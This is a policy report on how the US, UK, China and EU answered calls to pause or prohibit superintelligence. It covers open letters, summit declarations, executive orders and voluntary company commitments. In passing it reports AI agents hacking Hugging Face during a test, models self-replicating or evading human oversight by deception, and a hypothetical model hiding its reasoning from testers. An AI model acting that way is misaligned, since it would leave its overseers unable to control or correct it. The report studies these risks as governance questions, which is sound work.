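# How governments responded to calls to prohibit superintelligence

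## What were governments asked to prohibit?

As of early December 2026, none of the four governments covered here (the United States, the United Kingdom, China, and the European Union) has endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks. But their statements about its risks have changed since 2023.

The demand for a ban grew out of fast progress in general-purpose AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic train large models that write, program and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many leading companies want to build superintelligence within the coming decade, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has organised the best-known calls for a halt.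 Scientists, former heads of state and some serving legislators have supported its calls or made their own demands.

No other national government appears to have endorsed a ban either, though with nearly 200 of them this is hard to confirm. The closest any came was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published on 21 September 2026 with the signatures of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones at a given time. The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that could verify compliance and convene states once AI passed certain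 levels of capability. Such an institution might one day administer a prohibition, but the signatories did not ask for one. Nobody had signed for the United States, the United Kingdom or China when the text was published.

A second joint text, the Paris Call, followed on 9 November. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say that they share a duty to build advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all", which suggests that they intend to build it. They expect its responsible development to drive economic, scientific and social progress in their countries. When Pope Leo XIV, who is a head of state as well as a religious leader, said in October that AI must be "disarmed", he was urging governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, as Silverman reported in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed'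 ahead of weapons talks* (2026). Such a ban would restrict one use of AI, whatever the system's level of ability.

### Three terms

"Superintelligence" has no settled legal meaning, and its opponents define it differently. The Future of Life Institute's note introducing its statement describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release for the same statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most cognitive tasks", a threshold a system could reach years earlier. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would count a system that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The British MP Alex Sobel's bill, as the law firm Pinsent Masons describes it, applies to systems that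 could displace or subvert human authorities and so endanger national security.

President Trump has made the word more ambiguous. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he announced that artificial intelligence was now "officially called super intelligence", as Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). The leaders who spoke after him still called it artificial intelligence. When Trump added that every major technology brings challenges and that "superintelligence is no exception", he was talking about AI in general, not stating an American position on machines that outthink people.

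Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A small-scale warning came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Statement* that a UN scientific panel then warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and concluded that the companies had already lost control of their products. The incident can be explained without going that far. People calling for a ban fear something worse than agents that break out of a test. They fear a system so much better than people at planning that people could not regain control of it. Borenstein summarised the panel's view as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

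Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI with little or no human involvement, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. It makes a ban harder to draft, because if progress can suddenly accelerate, lawmakers cannot count on seeing superintelligence coming and stopping just short of it. A draft treaty addressing this problem appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. States would promise not to build superintelligence. They would also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward" it, because no one knows when further progress would produce it. A government that signed would therefore give up a good deal of AI research that is nowhere near superintelligence.

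### The four main calls

The first big call was directed at companies before governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange this quickly. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) covered the letter, and the institute now lists 31,810 signatures. The letter called for a verifiable pause but, as Fortune pointed out, did not explain how anyone would verify it. It also did not specify how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", which a legislature would have needed to draft a law.

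The same letter contains a second list of requests, which has held up better. The signatories asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. A government could do several of these things without pausing anything and still truthfully say it was acting on the letter.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop building anything. The Center later described the statement as "acknowledging AI extinction risks", and a government could agree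 with it just by acknowledging those risks.

Maria Ressa, a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, unveiled the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025 with more than 200 signatories, The Hans India reported in *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*. The launch was timed for the UN General Assembly. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and several former presidents and prime ministers. They asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning limits that no one may cross. The lines should be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", according to the call as quoted by CoinGeek. Their request did not specify the lines, so a government could have fully supported it and still favoured building superintelligence. *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer,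 included a prediction that little concrete would come of the call, largely because of American opposition. With less than a month to the deadline, governments have reached no such agreement.

Most of the later argument refers to a statement that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project ("strong public buy-in"). They include five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

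The reported number of signatories varies by source. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 soon after the launch. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015. The counts may date from different times. They all come from the organisers or from groups that share their aims, and are better evidence of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion.

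The signatories do not quite agree on whether the proposal is a ban. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions can be defended, because the text forbids development from the day it becomes law, as a ban does, but also describes how the prohibition would end. In that respect it resembles the licensing of a drug or a reactor, where nobody may proceed until someone has shown that it is safe.

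Deciding whether the conditions hold is a harder problem, because the statement doesn't say who would judge scientific consensus or how to measure public buy-in. The institute published a US poll alongside the statement, which suggests one possible measure. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% thought it should be developed only after confirmation that people could control it safely. The poll comes from a campaigning organization and covers only one country, and Transformer disclosed that the institute donates to its publisher. Still, if the figures are roughly right, the United States was far from meeting the condition of public buy-in.

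By the autumn of 2026 the institute was also asking for a narrower measure, a limit on recursive self-improvement. Aguirre's statement of 24 September called on every country to license AI systems before development as well as before release, and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Four days later his colleague Brakel (2026), answering the 22 leaders in *Statement*, asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe, and said the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had made the same demand. Recursive self-improvement is a way of working inside companies, so an inspector could in principle check for it. However, AI already does part of the work in AI research, so most of the difficulty is in deciding how much automation would count, and Brakel did not say.

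### Why a pause and a prohibition need different answers

These requests call for different decisions, so a good answer to one may not address another. News reports and parliamentary questions tend to combine them into a single demand to "stop AI".

Companies decide whether to adopt a voluntary pause. A government can encourage it, criticise it or stay out of it, but whatever the government does, the issue lapses once the proposed period ends. The six-month pause proposed in March 2023 would have ended that September, so a government that had said nothing by then had in effect refused.

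To impose a moratorium by law, ministers have to find or create the legal power, define which training runs it covers, work out how to detect a breach and decide what happens when the moratorium ends. A government can object to any of these steps on practical grounds without taking a view on whether superintelligence is dangerous. It can also reasonably say that a six-month moratorium is too short to achieve much.

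A conditional prohibition has no fixed end date. It stays in force until its conditions are met, so the burden falls on those who want to build superintelligence, and they no longer gain from delay. A government that rejects such a prohibition accepts that development may go ahead before scientists broadly agree that it is safe, unless the government argues that a ban could not work or that another rule would provide the same safety. Those arguments are respectable, but the government has to make them. Pointing to the good that AI does in hospitals does not answer the request, because the statement's backers say that they want such tools too and object only to superintelligence. That reply would have been more relevant in March 2023, when the threshold was GPT-4 and a pause might have delayed useful products.

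Some proposals combine these forms. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. A politician could consistently support one of these measures and reject the other.

### Kinds of answer

Suppose a legislator asks a minister, "Will the government prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely?" The replies below are invented.

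- Endorsement: "Yes, and we will introduce a bill this session."
- Reasoned rejection: "No, because we could not check compliance abroad, and a ban at home would only move the work elsewhere."
- Substitute measure, an action offered in place of the ban: "We are doubling the budget for testing the most advanced models."
- Acknowledgement of risk without an answer: "We take the possibility of losing control of these systems extremely seriously."
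- Deflection, a reply to a different question from the one asked: "AI is already helping our doctors to find cancers earlier."
- Silence: the legislator writes in March and has heard nothing by December.

These categories are this report's own, and one reply can fall into several. A minister who says "No, but we share the concern and are paying for more testing" has rejected the ban, acknowledged the risk and offered a substitute. A "no" without a reason is still a clear answer, but a less useful one. Telling a substitute measure from a deflection takes some judgement. More testing of frontier models is relevant to the danger the legislator raised, even if it prohibits nothing, whereas cancer screening is not. Silence is the easiest response to read too much into. Governments ignore most open letters, so silence counts as an answer only where someone asked a government directly and had reason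 to expect a reply.

### Whose words count

A government's position is what its head, ministers or official spokespeople say in that capacity, together with the documents it adopts and the joint texts it signs. When Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call as President of the European Commission, she committed the Commission to its wording, which a European Parliament resolution would not have done. In China, the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, the country's cabinet, set policy, and foreign ministry spokespeople state it to the world. Statements by professors at state universities do not represent the government's position, even if the professors are well connected.

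Backbenchers, who are British legislators with no government post, speak for themselves and not for the government. So do parliamentary committees, even when the governing party has a majority on them. In September 2026, more than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Headlines saying that "UK lawmakers" wanted a ban were accurate, although British policy was against one. Similarly, a bill that two members of Congress have introduced becomes US law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

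The signatures of advisers and former office-holders are the most likely to be mistaken for government positions, because organisers of open letters put these names at the top of the list. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, signed the October 2025 statement, but that did not make a prohibition the policy of the Holy See. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Their signatures are evidence that people with experience of government consider a ban conceivable, but they do not commit any government to one.

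On the sidelines of the General Assembly, Burnham told business leaders that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI. He was the person best placed to state Britain's position, but his statement left open whether those standards should forbid anything.

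## How did governments respond in 2023 and 2024?

None of the four governments halted, or proposed to halt, the training of an AI model in 2023 or 2024. They negotiated voluntary pledges with companies, set up public bodies to test models and met at summits. The United States also required developers to report their largest training runs. Much of this resembles the second list of requests in the pause letter of March 2023, which covered audits and tracking. Officials said very little about the letter's main request, a six-month halt.

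The pause letter's signatories wanted companies to stop before training a more powerful model, while politicians mostly wanted companies to check a model after training and before release. The difference hardly matters for a faulty medical chatbot, because nobody is hurt until patients use it. It matters a great deal if a model could become dangerous while it is still inside the company, as people worried about loss of control fear.

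### The first replies, spring 2023

Peter Doocy of Fox News asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter on 30 March 2023, a day after it became public. He said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she replied that the administration had already addressed many of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for developers from October 2022. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate federal policy.

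Doocy then turned to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that the letter did not go far enough. Yudkowsky wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Doocy read out Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others laughed. Doocy said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. Jean-Pierre referred again to the comprehensive process, a phrase she used five times in all, and did so once more when he asked whether Biden worried about AI becoming self-aware.

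Jean-Pierre deflected the questions, though she briefly acknowledged the risk near the end ("We are taking this very seriously"). But Doocy had asked about regulation in general, and then whether everyone dying sounded bad, and never whether Biden would support a pause. She was also speaking a day after the letter came out, when the administration may not have had a position. The exchange is weak evidence of American policy, and better evidence of how outlandish the extinction warning seemed to people in the room.

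Biden took a similar question more seriously five days later, when a reporter asked him at the start of a meeting with his science advisers whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen. It could be," he said, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023). He acknowledged that AI might be dangerous, and nobody asked him to go further. He had just told the advisers that technology companies should make sure their products are safe "before making them public", which would place the safety check at release.

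In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023. It left AI to existing regulators, each in its own sector, an approach that the Institute for Government (2023) described as light touch. The white paper does not mention the proposed pause, and it can hardly have been a rebuff to the pause letter, although the timing made it look like one. The letter was dated a week earlier but became public only as the white paper came out, and officials had been drafting the paper with outside advisers long before that.

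The British government's tone changed within weeks. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, later conceded to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee that the white paper had "stressed innovation perhaps at the expense of safety", though he said this was true only of its tone (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

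The most direct reply to the pause letter that spring came from members of the European Parliament. In April, Tudorache, Benifei and Voss (2023) and nine other members, all working on the EU's AI Act, published a letter asking AI companies to show restraint and "maintain control over the evolution" of the AI they were building. The Jerusalem Post reported that they also called on Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a summit. According to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation*, the summit would aim to agree on preliminary principles for the "development, control and deployment" of very powerful AI.

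Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members steering the AI Act through the Parliament, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", but also a signal that the subject needed serious political attention. This amounted to rejecting a pause with little explanation, and the twelve legislators sought a summit instead. They could not commit the European Union to anything, but their view counted for more than that of most legislators because they were negotiating the law that would govern these models. In November, Britain hosted roughly the kind of summit they wanted.

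### Pledges and reporting duties in Washington

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. The fact sheet, listed in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, applied the pledges about particular models only to those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then released. The pause letter had used almost exactly the same threshold, but its signatories wanted companies to stop there, while the White House wanted companies to test the more powerful models.

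The testing was to be "red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists what testers should look for. Most of the list concerns misuse, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, but it also includes a model's capacity to control physical systems and to "self-replicate", or copy itself. Self-replication is directly relevant to loss of control because people cannot easily shut down a system that has copied itself onto other computers.

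The companies promised to share information about dangerous capabilities, protect their unreleased models from theft and publish reports when they released new ones. They also promised to keep developing and deploying frontier systems to help with problems such as climate change and cancer. They did not commit to any particular action if a test came out badly.

The pledges were a substitute for what the pause letter had asked for, and the administration was open about their limits. Officials called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on much the same issues took effect. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action". Congress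 has not passed a general law on frontier AI since then, so the commitments, which never carried a penalty, may still formally be in force.

Biden imposed the first binding duties on 30 October 2023 with *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register deal with other matters, such as discrimination, jobs and the government's own use of AI, but a definition and a reporting rule are relevant here.

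Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses. Biden's three examples of such risks were making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example could cover a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities as well as a model that hides from its developers. The second reading seems more natural, and it would mean that a president had put loss of control in the same legal category as biological weapons and hacking.

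The reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, such models. They had to describe their training plans, say how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft, and hand over the results of their red-teaming. Until the Secretary set a more refined test, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

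An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The order also required owners of computing clusters to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Training a model at the 10^26 reporting threshold would take about 12 days on a cluster of that capacity running at its theoretical maximum, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its maximum. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

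Counting the arithmetic operations used in training is useful to a regulator because a company can calculate the number before it starts, whereas it learns what the model can do only afterwards. But the count is a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. Biden allowed for this by telling the Secretary to update the threshold regularly. Until that happened, a model trained with less computing than the threshold did not trigger the reporting rule, even if it was good at deceiving its overseers.

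If a company had crossed the threshold and its testers had found that the model could copy itself to outside servers, the company would have had to report the result and anything it had done about the problem, since self-replication was on the interim list of tests. It could then have carried on training, because the reporting rule gave the Secretary of Commerce no power to stop it. Biden came closest to restricting training when he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training and use of models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

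Biden's October 2023 executive order was another substitute for a ban, though a stronger one than the July pledges. Under the order, the government would have learned who was training the largest models, which it would need to know before it could enforce any ban. Biden didn't explain why he went no further, but the order's opening section suggests a reason. He wrote that the speed of progress in AI "compels the United States to lead", and a country that wants to lead is unlikely to order its own companies to stop.

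President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he restored some similar tasks in an order of June 2026, but that order relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing.

### London and Brussels quote the extinction warning

In the autumn of 2023, two European leaders read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in major speeches. Von der Leyen did so on 13 September in her annual address to the European Parliament (European Commission, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). A similar warning had drawn laughter in Washington six months earlier.

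She proposed a global framework built on "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation", ANSA (2023) reported, and an expert panel for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. She did not call for anyone to stop. In the same speech she promised AI start-ups faster access to Europe's supercomputers to train their models, according to Science|Business' *Artificial intelligence start-ups to get easier access to EU supercomputers* (2023). This is consistent with her warning of extinction if the start-ups' models are small and harmless, but she might have been expected to say which models she considered dangerous. She acknowledged the risk and offered other measures in place of a prohibition, mainly the AI Act, which was then still under negotiation.

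Sunak was more specific on 26 October. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could "lose control of AI completely", through the kind of AI that people sometimes call superintelligence. Few heads of government had been so blunt. He then quoted the extinction statement, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over this now and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because the consequences would be so serious.

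Sunak chose to have AI models tested. He said that only the companies were checking their own models for danger, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, on top of the £100 million it had already put into a taskforce on the subject. It would not "rush to regulate", and Sunak gave two reasons, a general presumption in favour of innovation and the difficulty of writing sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reported that he repeated both when he took questions afterwards.

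Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed Sunak's second reason the same day. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called it "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. This is a good reply for present-day harms such as bias, but it is less convincing for superintelligence, which nobody has been able to study. Sunak's argument is still weak there, because ignorance does not obviously favour letting development continue. The pause letter's signatories had also started from the fact that nobody understood these systems, and had concluded that companies should wait.

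Sunak never mentioned a pause or a ban, but his refusal to rush regulation implicitly covers both. The speech is therefore best classed as a reasoned rejection, together with an acknowledgement of risk and a substitute measure. He also said his long-term aim was to make sure that AI systems are safe "before they are released", the same checkpoint Biden had chosen in April.

The institute grew out of the taskforce. Camrose explained its work to the Lords committee on 28 November, when the institute was about a month old. It would evaluate frontier models, research safety and exchange information with other countries. He said its budget would be about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade. The leading companies had agreed to submit their models for evaluation, but no Chinese company had.

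The Bishop of Leeds, who sat on the committee, asked what sanction a company would face if it declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose said that the company might be breaking an existing rule, and that if it was not, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate quickly. So if the institute found a model dangerous, ministers would have no special power over the developer until Parliament passed a law. Camrose expected binding requirements eventually and had "no philosophical objection" to legislation, but said that the evidence to support it did not yet exist anywhere in the world. Lizzie Greenhalgh, one of his officials, defended the voluntary approach on the grounds that it let the institute start work immediately.

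These answers addressed the questions that members asked, none of which was about a halt. Camrose said that the government would be very much in favour of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, if it were possible to "cryogenically freeze AI in its current state". He was expressing concern that later versions of these models would be more powerful, not endorsing a pause.

The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has outlasted the government that founded it. It is the most durable product of this period, and ministers still cite it when legislators ask them about superintelligence.

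### What the signatories agreed at Bletchley

Sunak's summit met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. He had set a modest goal for it, a first international statement about the nature of the risks, and he got one. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union put their names to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined them a year later. The United States and China both signed, so this is one of the few texts on AI risk that all four governments covered here have endorsed. (China had also set out its own position that autumn.)

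The signatories wrote that substantial risks may arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. They thought these problems were hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were officially acknowledging that AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. But their wording was much vaguer than Sunak's a week earlier, since an "issue of control" might just mean that a chatbot ignores an instruction.

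The signatories committed mostly to talk and study. They resolved to identify risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them, support an international network of safety researchers and meet again in 2024. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Each government would also develop its own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances", and could do almost nothing at home without breaching these commitments.

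The declaration does not contain the words superintelligence, extinction or pause, and it does not describe any result or level of ability that should lead a developer to stop. These omissions reveal little about any single government, because a text that needs the consent of 29 parties contains only what the most reluctant of them will accept, but they do show the limit of what the parties could agree on together. Read as a reply to the pause letter, the declaration acknowledges the risk but offers research and cooperation instead of a pause.

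On the second day, a smaller group went a little further. Ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta recognised the importance of working together on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The list of governments does not include China.

### How close did the Seoul commitments come to a halt?

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. On its first day, they announced that 16 companies had agreed to a new set of voluntary promises. The companies included the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) does not list the Chinese government among those behind the summit's main declaration.

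AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text of the companies' promises. Each company would set a threshold for intolerable severe risk, then check how close its models were to it before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would publish a framework explaining this by the next summit, in France. "In the extreme", the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

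The word "develop" makes this promise the closest thing to a conditional halt in the whole period. In 2023 the companies had promised to test and report, but had not said what they would do if a test went badly. Here they accepted that there could be models they should not build. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to follow.

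The Seoul commitments fall far short of the conditional prohibition that campaigners asked for in October 2025, because a company may start development whenever it likes and stops only if it concludes that it has crossed a threshold it set itself. The companies were supposed to take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no outsider can overrule them. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they publicly explained why.

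A company's model might begin, halfway through training, to hide its reasoning from the people testing it. This may not count as a severe risk under the company's framework, in which case the framework requires no action. If it does count, the company decides whether a fix has worked well enough for training to continue, knowing that its competitors are still training and need not stop even if it does. A legal ban would bind all of them at once, at least within one country, which is much of the reason for wanting a law.

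The commitments are therefore a substitute for a ban, though they address the same question. Governments did not give up or impose anything by announcing them. The commitments still have some value because they gave outsiders a published standard to hold each company to, and they remain in place. The British government added companies to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that the additions were Nvidia, Magic AI and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

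At Seoul, ministers from 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for the development and deployment of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would include the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without proper safeguards. Their examples of such risks included help with chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. Shared thresholds would have removed one of the main weaknesses in the companies' promises, that each company sets its own thresholds. But governments still had not agreed on any when the 22 leaders published their call in September 2026.

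## Why did Washington turn to deregulation in 2025?

Donald Trump's second administration withdrew the only binding federal duties on developers of frontier AI, refused to sign an international statement, and spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from writing their own rules. But it kept testing models for dangerous abilities. To justify the change, officials said that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated and that a country that slowed down would lose to China, and they often mixed the two arguments. Neither argument explains very well why the administration withdrew the federal duties.

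### The January orders

In their platform of July 2024, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he criticised diversity programmes and open borders, then cancelled dozens of Biden's orders at once. The AI order was 59th on the list, at item (ggg), according to the legal notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

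The revocation ended the Commerce Department's mandate to collect reports on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024 the department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it never finalised the rule, so the companies' duty to report had hardly begun. From January 2025, federal officials had to rely mostly on what companies chose to tell them about their largest training runs.

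Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, the economy and security. Trump's advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

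AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes this order as applying mainly to government, and the order had little direct effect on companies. But it changed how officials had to assess safety measures. An agency drafting guidance on tests for self-replication, for example, now had to consider whether the guidance was an obstacle to American dominance in AI, though the agency could still conclude that it wasn't.

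At this stage, the turn to deregulation seems to have had little to do with superintelligence. Trump did not use the word "risk" in the order, and he mentioned safety only in citing the title of the Biden order he had revoked. The only fault he named in AI systems was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden had put rules about discrimination and rules about dangerous models into one document, and Republicans who objected to the discrimination rules got rid of both.

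### What Vance said in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to an international audience for the first time on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). In his best-known line, he said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025) but by building power plants and chip factories.

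Vance also said that restricting AI's development now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead and would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He was not replying to any particular proposal, but his argument would apply to a pause or a prohibition. It is stronger against a broad pause than against a ban on superintelligence alone, since most of the uses he went on to praise, in medicine, law and manufacturing, do not require superintelligence.

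Vance did leave some room for safety, saying near the end that focusing on opportunity did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from acquiring AI that "threatens" Americans. These were in effect promises of security against other people. He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits the risk of misuse but not of loss of control, because a sabre never acts on its own.

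The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, as Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. Britain also declined. China was among the roughly 60 signatories, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology. The statement was about making AI inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy, and it did not commit signatories to stop anything, so the refusal is easy to over-interpret. Still, the United States had signed the main texts at Bletchley and Seoul, and this time it took part in the summit but did not sign.

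### The safety institute loses "safety"

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration had created the institute, the American counterpart of Britain's. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

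The renamed centre did much the same work as before. It remained the industry's main federal contact for testing, and it kept making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating models for abilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick's department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also told it to assess foreign AI systems. That September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, judging them less capable and less secure than American ones.

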